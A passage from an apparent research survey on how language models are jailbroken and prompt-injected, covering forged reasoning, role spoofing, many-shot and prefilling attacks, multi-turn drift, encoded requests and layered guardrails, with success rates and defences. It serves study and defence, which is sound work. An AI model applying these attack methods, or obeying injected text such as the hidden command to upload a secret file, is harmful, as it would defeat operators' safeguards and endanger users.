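Ye and colleagues used the finding to build an attack. They inserted an argument for compliance into a user message or a tool result, and wrote it in the style of the target model's reasoning. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025 on 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded in 0% to 4% of cases. The new attack succeeded in 17% to 52% of cases on the three GPT-5 models and in more than 80% on the other three. In a separate test, agents summarised a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. An ordinary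 injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, while the forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%.

Two controls help explain why the attack works. Absurd arguments succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the models weren't being persuaded. When another model reworded the forged text to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The reworded text scored 29% as reasoning, compared with 79% for the original forged text and 68% for the models' genuine reasoning.

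For ordinary injections, they wrapped one fixed command in 212 different templates, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. They then grouped 1,000 attempts on agents by how strongly the command itself registered as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Even among templates that all claimed to come from the user, attacks succeeded more often when the command registered more strongly as user text.

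The rewording experiment is good evidence of cause, although an automatic rewrite may change more than style. The agent trials are weaker evidence, because a template that raises the score might also make the command more effective in some other way. Ye and colleagues ran their probes on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They could not probe the GPT-5 models, whose weights are not public, so the attack's success is the only evidence for the explanation in those models.

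They conclude that models resist injections by memorising what known attacks look like rather than by tracking who is speaking. If that is right, a model can score very well on a benchmark and still fail when someone words the attack differently.

### Training an order of priority

Developers have mainly responded by training models to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared language models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, which should outrank tool results.

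Wallace and colleagues generated training examples with compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer the whole request. For the conflicting ones, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on their main tests, and by over 30% on jailbreaks, which they had deliberately left out of the training. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that looked like attacks, and they expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

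Guo and colleagues put the ranking into a formula, with developers (operators such as the lender) between system and user. Let $R_0$ be the set of all possible replies. Working down from the highest role, let $A_i$ be the replies that the $i$-th role's instructions allow, and $R_i$ the replies still open after that role:

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap A_i, \quad \text{unless nothing is left, in which case } R_i = R_{i-1}$$

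The lender's instructions forbid the model to reveal the threshold. If a user asks for an answer in Italian, the model should comply, because it can do so without revealing the threshold. But it should ignore a demand for the threshold itself, because any reply that met the demand would break the lender's instructions.

Taken literally, this rule would allow the model to follow the broker's instruction. The lender's system prompt doesn't forbid recommending someone else's loans, so doing so doesn't conflict with any higher-priority instruction. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating unrelated instructions as conflicts and training the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. The drawback is that people sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the steps in an installation guide.

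Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini using an attacker model that wrote conflicting messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Short programs graded the replies, so the model couldn't earn rewards by misleading a judge. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal set of prompt injections against agents.

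People who could revise their attacks still sometimes succeeded against the trained model. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers and offered a bounty for each combination of model and task. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked its replies. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. When the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

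*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five levels and penalises more severe violations more heavily.

### Forged boundaries

Ranking instructions by role helps only if the model identifies the roles correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more weight to whatever carries a privileged label, so a wrong label is itself a security problem. An attacker who passes for the user doesn't need to overcome the hierarchy, because the model gives the attacker's instructions the user's priority.

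Edelman and colleagues tested this kind of impersonation, which they call role spoofing, by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool result. In one test, they packed the contents of several real messages into a single message, so that the style suggested the wrong role. In the other, they filled messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and added imitation boundary markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong in the first test but failed the second. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes in the first. Models therefore use both style and apparent structure, in different proportions, and Ye and colleagues' finding that style overrides labels doesn't hold for every model.

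Attacks that combined both cues worked on every model tested. The experiments used tasks from AgentDojo to compare how often a model carried out a malicious task when the request came from the real user and when it came from forged user text in a tool result. This comparison matters more than the raw rate because models often refuse some plainly harmful tasks no matter who requests them.

| Model | Real user | Forged user text | Ratio |
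|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Opus 5 probably doesn't follow forged user messages more often than real ones, since equal rates are within the margin of error. The experiment also gave the attacker more freedom than many products would, because it left special characters in the injected text unchanged. With AgentDojo's usual formatting, which alters them, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. With another common format, it worked on both, at a little over 80% of the rate for real users.

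Edelman and colleagues' two-layer construction suggests why training leaves this gap. A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much a forged marker counts when the model looks for the latest role. At $\eta = 0$ the model always finds the true sender, and at $\eta = 1$ it can pick the forged one. In conversations without forged markers, every value of $\eta$ produces the same internal states and answers, so no amount of training on such conversations can teach the model which value is right.

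The researchers saw the same problem in practice. A small model trained from scratch first relied on style to identify roles. After training against misleading style, it resisted those attacks but became vulnerable to forged structure. The researchers then fine-tuned a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, separately against each kind of attack. Each resulting version did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. Training on forged markers gave no protection against misleading style, while training on misleading style gave a little protection against a few kinds of forged marker, but none against imitations of the markers that Qwen models use.

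### Separation by design

Some researchers have changed the model's architecture so that it doesn't have to work out roles from the text. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vector for each data token by 90 degrees, so a word in a document enters the network with a different vector from the same word in an instruction. In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this helped the models separate instructions from data and made prompt injections succeed less often, without any safety training. The tests covered single exchanges, where it is clear which text is data, but this is harder to decide in a long agent conversation. The rotation gives the model a reliable signal, but the rotated vectors still pass through the same attention layers as everything else, so the model must learn to use it.

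Another approach is to detect the confusion as it happens. The software that runs a model always has a record of each message's true role, so it can compare that with the role a probe infers from the model's activations. Ye and colleagues had left open whether their probes could detect attacks. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes for this and got AUROC scores of 0.63 to 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

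Edelman and colleagues did much better by training their probes on whole conversations made of random tokens. These probes separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly, and they outperformed probes trained on real injections at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Asking the model who had sent each passage also worked well, until the injected text included an instruction about how to answer that question. However, the probes detect only impersonation, so they would miss an instruction that the model correctly identifies as tool text but follows anyway.

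### Can training remove the weakness?

Ye and colleagues call the cause of prompt injection structural. Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof that models which process instructions and data through shared representations can't prevent it perfectly. They require that two untrusted texts with the same meaning, $u$ and $u'$, always lead to the same decisions:

$$u \equiv u' \implies \Pi\, Y(s \Vert u) = \Pi\, Y(s \Vert u')$$

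$s$ stands for the trusted instructions, $Y$ gives the probabilities of the model's possible actions, and $\Pi$ picks out security decisions such as refusing or calling a tool. A message can be encoded in endless ways, and no finite amount of training can guarantee that the model makes the same decision for all of them.

This standard is so strict that a model would violate it if an odd spelling lowered the probability of a refusal from 99.99% to 99.98%. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed.

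Pant and colleagues also argue that a model can't always recover where text came from. The lowest possible error, when trusted and untrusted text are equally common, is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It reaches 1, and the error reaches zero, only when the two don't overlap at all. They do overlap at the input, where a word has the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the model makes its decisions, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. Edelman and colleagues' construction also gives each word a single input vector, and it still identifies the sender every time. Shared input vectors alone therefore don't make the task impossible.

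Measured attack success rates have fallen, but they vary widely with the setting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

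Opus 5 did better still, and Anthropic's system card reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a broader test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Edelman and colleagues' experiment, however, Opus 5 followed forged users about as often as real ones. These results are compatible because the attackers used different techniques and were allowed to do different things. Resisting every attack in one setting is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to track roles.

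Training may be able to remove the weakness. A transformer can represent the correct rule, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models trained on forged markers may resist this particular attack entirely. But their results show that resisting known attacks doesn't reveal which rule a model has learned, so the next unfamiliar attack may work.

For that reason, David C recommends limits outside the model. He passes on a suggestion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to the level that person would be allowed. The lender's assistant could no longer send emails once it opened the broker's document, whatever the document said. It could still recommend the broker's loans, because that takes only a written reply.

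## How patterns in the context override safety training

To sort customers' emails into complaints, questions and applications, an employee of the lender can paste in a dozen old emails, each followed by its category, and add a new one at the end. The model will probably continue the list with the right category, although nobody trained it for this task or described the task to it. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) traces its first demonstration to GPT-3 and notes that it improves translation, summarisation, arithmetic and many tasks that users make up on the spot. Longer lists tend to work better, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites gains from contexts of up to a million tokens.

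Refusal training changes a model's weights and in-context learning doesn't, but the context still influences every token of the reply. After one harmful question, the model usually refuses, as it was trained to. After a hundred harmful questions, each followed by a full answer, a refusal would break the pattern, and the pattern may outweigh the training. The attacker doesn't have to command or persuade the model. A developer can't simply remove in-context learning, because the employee's list of emails depends on it too.

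### Many examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples it takes to outweigh refusal training. They had a model without such training write hundreds of harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the question they wanted answered at the end, and sent everything as a single query. Prompts this long had only just become practical, because the largest context windows, which limit how much text a model can read at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

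The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, for four kinds of request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

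The attack almost never worked with four examples, but its success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On a yes-or-no personality test, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give a psychopath's answers almost every time. However, a one-word answer is a much smaller failure than detailed instructions for a crime.

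An attacker who has no examples of the forbidden information they want can instead fill the prompt with varied examples on other subjects. Anil and colleagues tested this by asking questions about deception after examples on other subjects. Examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. On most other subjects, the mixture was less effective than matching examples, but it still succeeded more often as the prompt got longer.

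To describe the trend, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to particular harmful answers. It followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$n$ is the number of examples, $P$ is the probability of the harmful answer after those examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many questions. The left side falls towards zero as the harmful answer becomes certain. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as $n$ grows, and $K$ is a floor that adding more examples doesn't lower.

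With the invented values $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, and a question whose harmful answer is a single word, one example makes the left side 8, so the probability of that answer is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%. With 16 examples, the left side is $8/\sqrt{16} = 2$ and the probability is 13.5%. The probability rises to 37% with 64 examples, where the left side is 1, and to 61% with 256, where it is 0.5.

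Suppose more safety training doubles $C$ to 16. The attacker can still reach 37% by using 256 examples instead of 64, so the training makes the attack longer but doesn't stop it. If the training instead cut $\alpha$ to 0.1 and left $C$ at 8, the attacker would need $8^{10}$ examples, more than a billion, to reach 37%. Raising $K$ to 2 would keep the probability below 13.5% for any number of examples.

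The formula tracks the probability of one exact wording. For a long answer, that probability stays tiny even if the model always complies in some wording, so it isn't a success rate. The formula is still useful because it can show a weakness growing before any attack has succeeded.

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks. With more examples in the prompt, the model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 improved along the same kind of curve on six sets of questions about logic, trivia and common sense. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples. These results suggest that the jailbreak works through ordinary in-context learning, although different processes can produce similar curves. The researchers also replaced the user and assistant labels with unrelated words, such as the names of fruit. Over the first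 few exchanges, the model's internal representations of the new words came to resemble those of the original labels, a form of the role confusion described earlier.

Ordinary safety training raised the starting level of the curve but left the exponent almost unchanged. Anil and colleagues got the same result when they trained models to answer harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples. Adding examples of refusals to a prompt with 205 harmful examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, which fits Ganguli and colleagues' finding that examples of good conduct gave little protection. Placing warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, but Anil and colleagues didn't test whether the warnings also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

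Later work found that training can change the exponent. Panickssery, who had worked on the original study, and Ackerman reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long attacks that ended in a proper reply. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips role markers from user input, so that attackers have to invent substitutes. With both measures in place, extra examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of four test sets. On the fourth, extra examples still raised the likelihood, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that attacks from this fourth set would begin to work at about 256 examples, which would take four times as much text as the model could read.

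The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless pattern from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before. So a model can keep its in-context learning without staying vulnerable to harmful examples. The training attacks contained up to 65 examples, compared with ten in the earlier study, which may explain the different result. But the tests covered only one small model and at most 48 examples, and the original attack did most of its damage with more than 48.

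### The opening of the answer

A much shorter pattern can have the same effect if it comes at the start of the model's reply. Some services let the person calling a model write the first words of its reply, which is useful for forcing a particular format, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do the same. The model then continues as if it had written those words itself. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies an opening that agrees to a harmful request.

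Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why patterns in the context can override safety training. When they gave harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its replies with a few words of apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. A refusal usually continues as a refusal in ordinary text, so the base model had already learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

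The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose these factors are 0.5 and 0.8 before safety training, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.4. Training that cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged reduces the product to 0.0008, and the model will look very safe in a test with plain requests. But an attacker who supplies the first token removes the first factor, and the rest of the answer still has a probability of 0.8.

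Qi and colleagues tested whether real models had this problem by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful answers taken from a jailbroken model. At each token position, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

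A model that refuses harmful requests can still continue a harmful reply that has already been started for it. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" traces this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't begin with part of a harmful reply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers reward or penalize the model only for replies it produces itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it hardly ever receives a penalty for continuing one.

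Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given 40. Qi and colleagues then trained it to refuse 256 harmful requests. About half the time, they put the start of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway and refuse. They also trained it on ordinary requests to keep it useful. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the model scored only slightly lower on a test of general helpfulness.

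The same training also helped against Zou and colleagues' suffixes, which exploit the same weakness through the user's message by making the model more likely to begin by agreeing. The suffixes' success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Because many attacks still succeeded, shallow training can't fully explain why suffixes work.

Newer models can still have this weakness. In a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

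A company can stop users of its own website from prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, but it can't stop people who have downloaded the weights. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) excludes prefilling from its threat model in order to study failures that come from the model's own behaviour. A model could do well under that threat model and still fail almost completely when someone else runs it and prefills its replies.

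A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting, partway through a reply, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The paper reports that a simple classifier could read a clear signal of harm from the model's activations at those tokens, and that the signal grew clearer as the harmful answer got longer. The signal was much weaker in the activations at the words of the answer itself. So part of the problem is that nothing in ordinary generation makes the model use its internal representation of harm.

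*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision that governs the reply, rather than trying to spread refusals through the whole answer. The effects of this training extend across the assessment and peak around the decision, so they no longer depend on a stock refusal phrase.

### Drift over several turns

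In an ordinary chat window, an attacker can't invent earlier replies or write the beginning of the next one, but the model's real replies also go into the context. Someone who wants a fake pay slip from the lender's assistant could start with innocent questions about what pay slips contain, then ask for one small addition at a time. Each helpful reply adds to a pattern of helping with the subject, and the final request may ask for only slightly more than the one before. Xu and colleagues describe such attacks as building up context gradually over several turns.

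Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 conversational attacks across all the models. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and conversational attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

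Some models that looked similar on single prompts differed much more in conversation. The rate of successful attacks rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. But all three of Amazon's Nova models were harder to attack over several turns. Nova Lite's rate fell by 34.74 percentage points, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. Eight models' rates differed by more than 15 points between the two tests, so a ranking based on single prompts would be a poor guide to how models behave in conversation.

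These differences don't isolate the effect of additional turns. The single prompts used techniques such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the conversations used strategies such as role-play and reframing a refused request. A model may have been better prepared for one collection than the other. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal. The multi-turn figures also come from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, with almost five attacks in each. Attacks in the same conversation share a history, so they give less information than the same number of separate trials.

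In a better-controlled comparison from the study, the researchers tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode and kept the rest of the evaluation the same. Its multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on. The reasoning may work like the assessment in *ShallowDefend*, by having the model examine the request before it starts to reply, but the study didn't test why the rate fell. A result from one model doesn't establish that reasoning helps in general, and Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning shows that attackers can exploit it too. The difference still matters to operators, who may turn reasoning off to save time or money without telling their users.

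For every attack strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 points apart, so no strategy worked well on every model. Conley and Chang tested the models without an operator's system prompt or content filters, so a finished product could do better or worse.

### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour?

Experiments can only show that particular patterns outweigh particular training. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) tried to prove something more general. Their theorem has stronger conditions than people often suggest when they summarise it as showing that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has left with some probability.

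It treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

$P_-$ is the badly behaved source, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $w$ is the weight of the bad source before the user types anything. Wolf and colleagues sort the many sources of the model's training text into these two groups, so the model doesn't need to contain two separate parts. Safety training makes $w$ very small.

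A prompt $s$ changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If $w'$ is the weight of the bad source after the prompt, then

$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = \frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If the bad source is far more likely than the good one to produce the sentences in the prompt, the last fraction is large and the bad source gains weight. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence written by the bad source adds at least $\beta$, on average, to the logarithm of that fraction. The odds in favor of the bad source then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so it eventually outweighs the good source, however small its starting weight, as long as that weight is above zero.

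To measure the result, they give each sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They assume that the bad source has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever text comes before. The theorem then guarantees that some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is any small margin, and that the prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

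$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Suppose the lender's assistant has an insulting source with a weight of two in a billion, so that $\log(1/w)$ is 20. With $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $(20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10$, or about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the insults a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence. The values of $\log(1/w)$ and $\beta$ used here fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, which were 18 to 30 for $\log(1/w)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$.

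They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, had it write text, and prompted the safety-trained version with that text. The safety-trained model's behaviour turned negative after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. For the same model without safety training, the estimated $\beta$ was a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

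The theorem applies only if the model contains a bad source that keeps misbehaving whatever the context, which is a stronger assumption than the popular summary suggests. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sentence. A model that insults a customer once in a billion sentences and then always apologises can still produce insults, but it doesn't necessarily contain a source that keeps producing them.

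The theorem's assumption that every sentence adds a fixed amount of evidence is also doubtful. If it held, the probability of the harmful answer in many-shot attacks should approach its final value exponentially fast. Anil and colleagues measured a much slower power law, which suggests that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an extension of the theorem, where the required length depends differently on $w$. Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that training can also change how strongly the context affects the model. In the theorem's terms, such training would lower $\beta$ instead of only shrinking $w$.

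Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists without giving an attacker a practical way to find it. The proof draws the prompt from the bad source, which nobody can separate from a real model. The experiment used a fine-tuned copy as a substitute, but few people can make such a copy of a commercial model whose weights are secret. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the prompt length needed, so a clever attacker may find a shorter prompt that works.

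Two extensions of the theorem cover system prompts and conversations. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour makes the required attack longer, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more text in total than in a single prompt. This could help explain why the Nova models did better over several turns, but Cisco's study didn't examine that explanation.

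A third extension covers a system that drafts several replies and shows only the best one. Choosing from 16 drafts adds $\log 16$ to the sum in brackets, which lengthens the prompt in the lender's example by less than a third of a sentence. Yet when Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models, the ones that worked this way were the hardest to break. The theorem assumes an ideal prompt, which human attackers don't have, so a safeguard that barely lengthens that prompt can still stop many of them.

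The theorem also assumes a model with fixed weights and none of the separate classifiers that can screen prompts and replies in deployment, and it measures behavior only in the next sentence. Although a single rude sentence is a complete failure for a chatbot that should be polite, a single harmful sentence about chemistry is not a working set of instructions, and a prompt can't guarantee accurate instructions from a model that lacks the knowledge.

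## Bypassing guardrails

So far, the only obstacle for the forger who wants a fake pay slip has been the model's training to refuse. Companies that run the strongest models now add several other checks, an approach known as defence in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5. Each safeguard has gaps, but together they make misuse very difficult. The difficulty depends partly on whether the same disguise gets an attacker past more than one safeguard.

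### The layers around a model

Suppose the lender's assistant had every common kind of check. The forger's message would go first to an input classifier, typically a small model trained to recognise harmful requests. It can stop a plain request for a forged pay slip before it reaches the main model. It will probably miss a request in a code it can't read, or one spread over several innocent-looking messages. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from FAR.AI, recommends filters that decode common encodings, read text inside images and take the earlier conversation into account.

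The model may still refuse a message that gets through. It has the whole context and can understand it better than a small classifier can, but the attacker's text also acts on it directly, through the weaknesses described in the last two sections. Refusal training by itself can give almost no protection against attacks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made plainly, but complied between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject tested under three different attacks.

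While the model generates a reply, a monitor can run probes on its activations and stop the reply if they indicate harm. Timm and colleagues think these monitors are often harder to fool than text filters because they depend on the model's own processing of the request, though developers have to calibrate them. Another kind of monitor reads the model's reasoning, which may describe the answer in plain words even when the reply is encoded. An operator like the lender, which rents a model over the internet, can't reach its activations and would depend on the developer to run the probes.

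An output classifier reads the model's reply, so disguising the request doesn't defeat it. But it may miss a reply written in code, or harmless-looking fragments that the attacker puts together later. On Fable 5, a less capable Anthropic model answers blocked requests.

The last layer is a later review of logs. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks. A reviewer can notice forty versions of one request in an evening, or connect pieces from separate conversations, which a classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't do. The review comes too late to stop the forger from getting his pay slip, but it can lead to a closed account, and it gives the developer examples for training the other layers.

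Developers also choose which subjects their classifiers cover. Anthropic lists fraud and scams among the topics outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although separate classifiers block some of the topics on that list. Someone who wants a forged pay slip may therefore meet fewer obstacles than someone who wants malware. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, according to Davies's undated talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

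An attack has to pass every layer that applies to it. With three layers, where $L_i$ means that the attack gets past layer $i$:

$$P(\text{bypass}) = P(L_1)\times P(L_2 \mid L_1)\times P(L_3 \mid L_1, L_2)$$

Suppose a system has three layers of guardrails, and each stops 90% of attacks. If their failures were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get through. But if all three were trained on similar examples, an attack that gets past the first might have a 50% chance of getting past each of the others. Then 2.5% of attacks (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) would get through, 25 times as many. This is a reason to combine checks that work on different evidence, such as the prompt, the activations and the reply, instead of adding a third text filter.

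The layers also make it harder to judge whether someone has broken a system. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, a security researcher announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's release. Anthropic disputed it, arguing that the technique hadn't bypassed the safety classifiers. Both sides could have been right, since a prompt can overcome a model's refusal while the classifiers around it still work.

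### Abilities that safety training didn't reach

Encoded requests can get past the model's refusal training as well as the filters. During pre-training, a model learns languages, codes and file formats that nobody planned to teach it, and refusal training covers far less than pre-training does. Wei and colleagues call this weakness mismatched generalisation, and encoded requests exploit it.

The clearest example in Wei and colleagues' study is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain text using 64 characters. The training data for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 apparently included enough Base64 for the models to follow encoded instructions directly. Encoded requests look nothing like the ones the models were trained to refuse, so the models could interpret and answer them without a refusal becoming likely.

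Wei and colleagues also tested the two halves of the attack separately. Encoding the request helped the attack more than asking for an encoded reply, but doing both worked by far the best. They conclude that the readable beginning of a model's own answer normally helps trigger a refusal. An encoded answer removes that cue, much as prefilling does.

An attacker can disguise a request by swapping letters for digits that look like them, replacing a sensitive word with a synonym or splitting it into pieces, or translating the whole request into another language. Other attacks make the request openly but in an unusual situation, such as a long run of unrelated requests or a demand for the answer in a data format like JSON.

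A model can follow harmful instructions written in a code only if it can read the code, so greater ability can make a model more vulnerable unless its safety training expands too. Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. By that standard, a small input classifier in front of a large model is a weak point, because the model can read inputs that the classifier can't.

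Low attack success rates can be hard to interpret. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models against 20 attacks and found that attacks sometimes failed because the model couldn't carry out the disguised task, so a weak model can look safer than a strong one. To check whether an attack failed for this reason, a tester can put a harmless request in the same disguise and see whether the model answers it.

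Developers can defend against any particular format by adding it to the training data or filters. Nobody can list every format in advance, so in practice security depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find one that still works.

### How attackers find what works

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), most searches for attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them against the target model, keeps the best and uses them to propose more. The proposals can come from a person, a mathematical procedure or another language model. Of the 34 attack methods that Xu and colleagues compare in their survey, 28 need no access to the target's weights.

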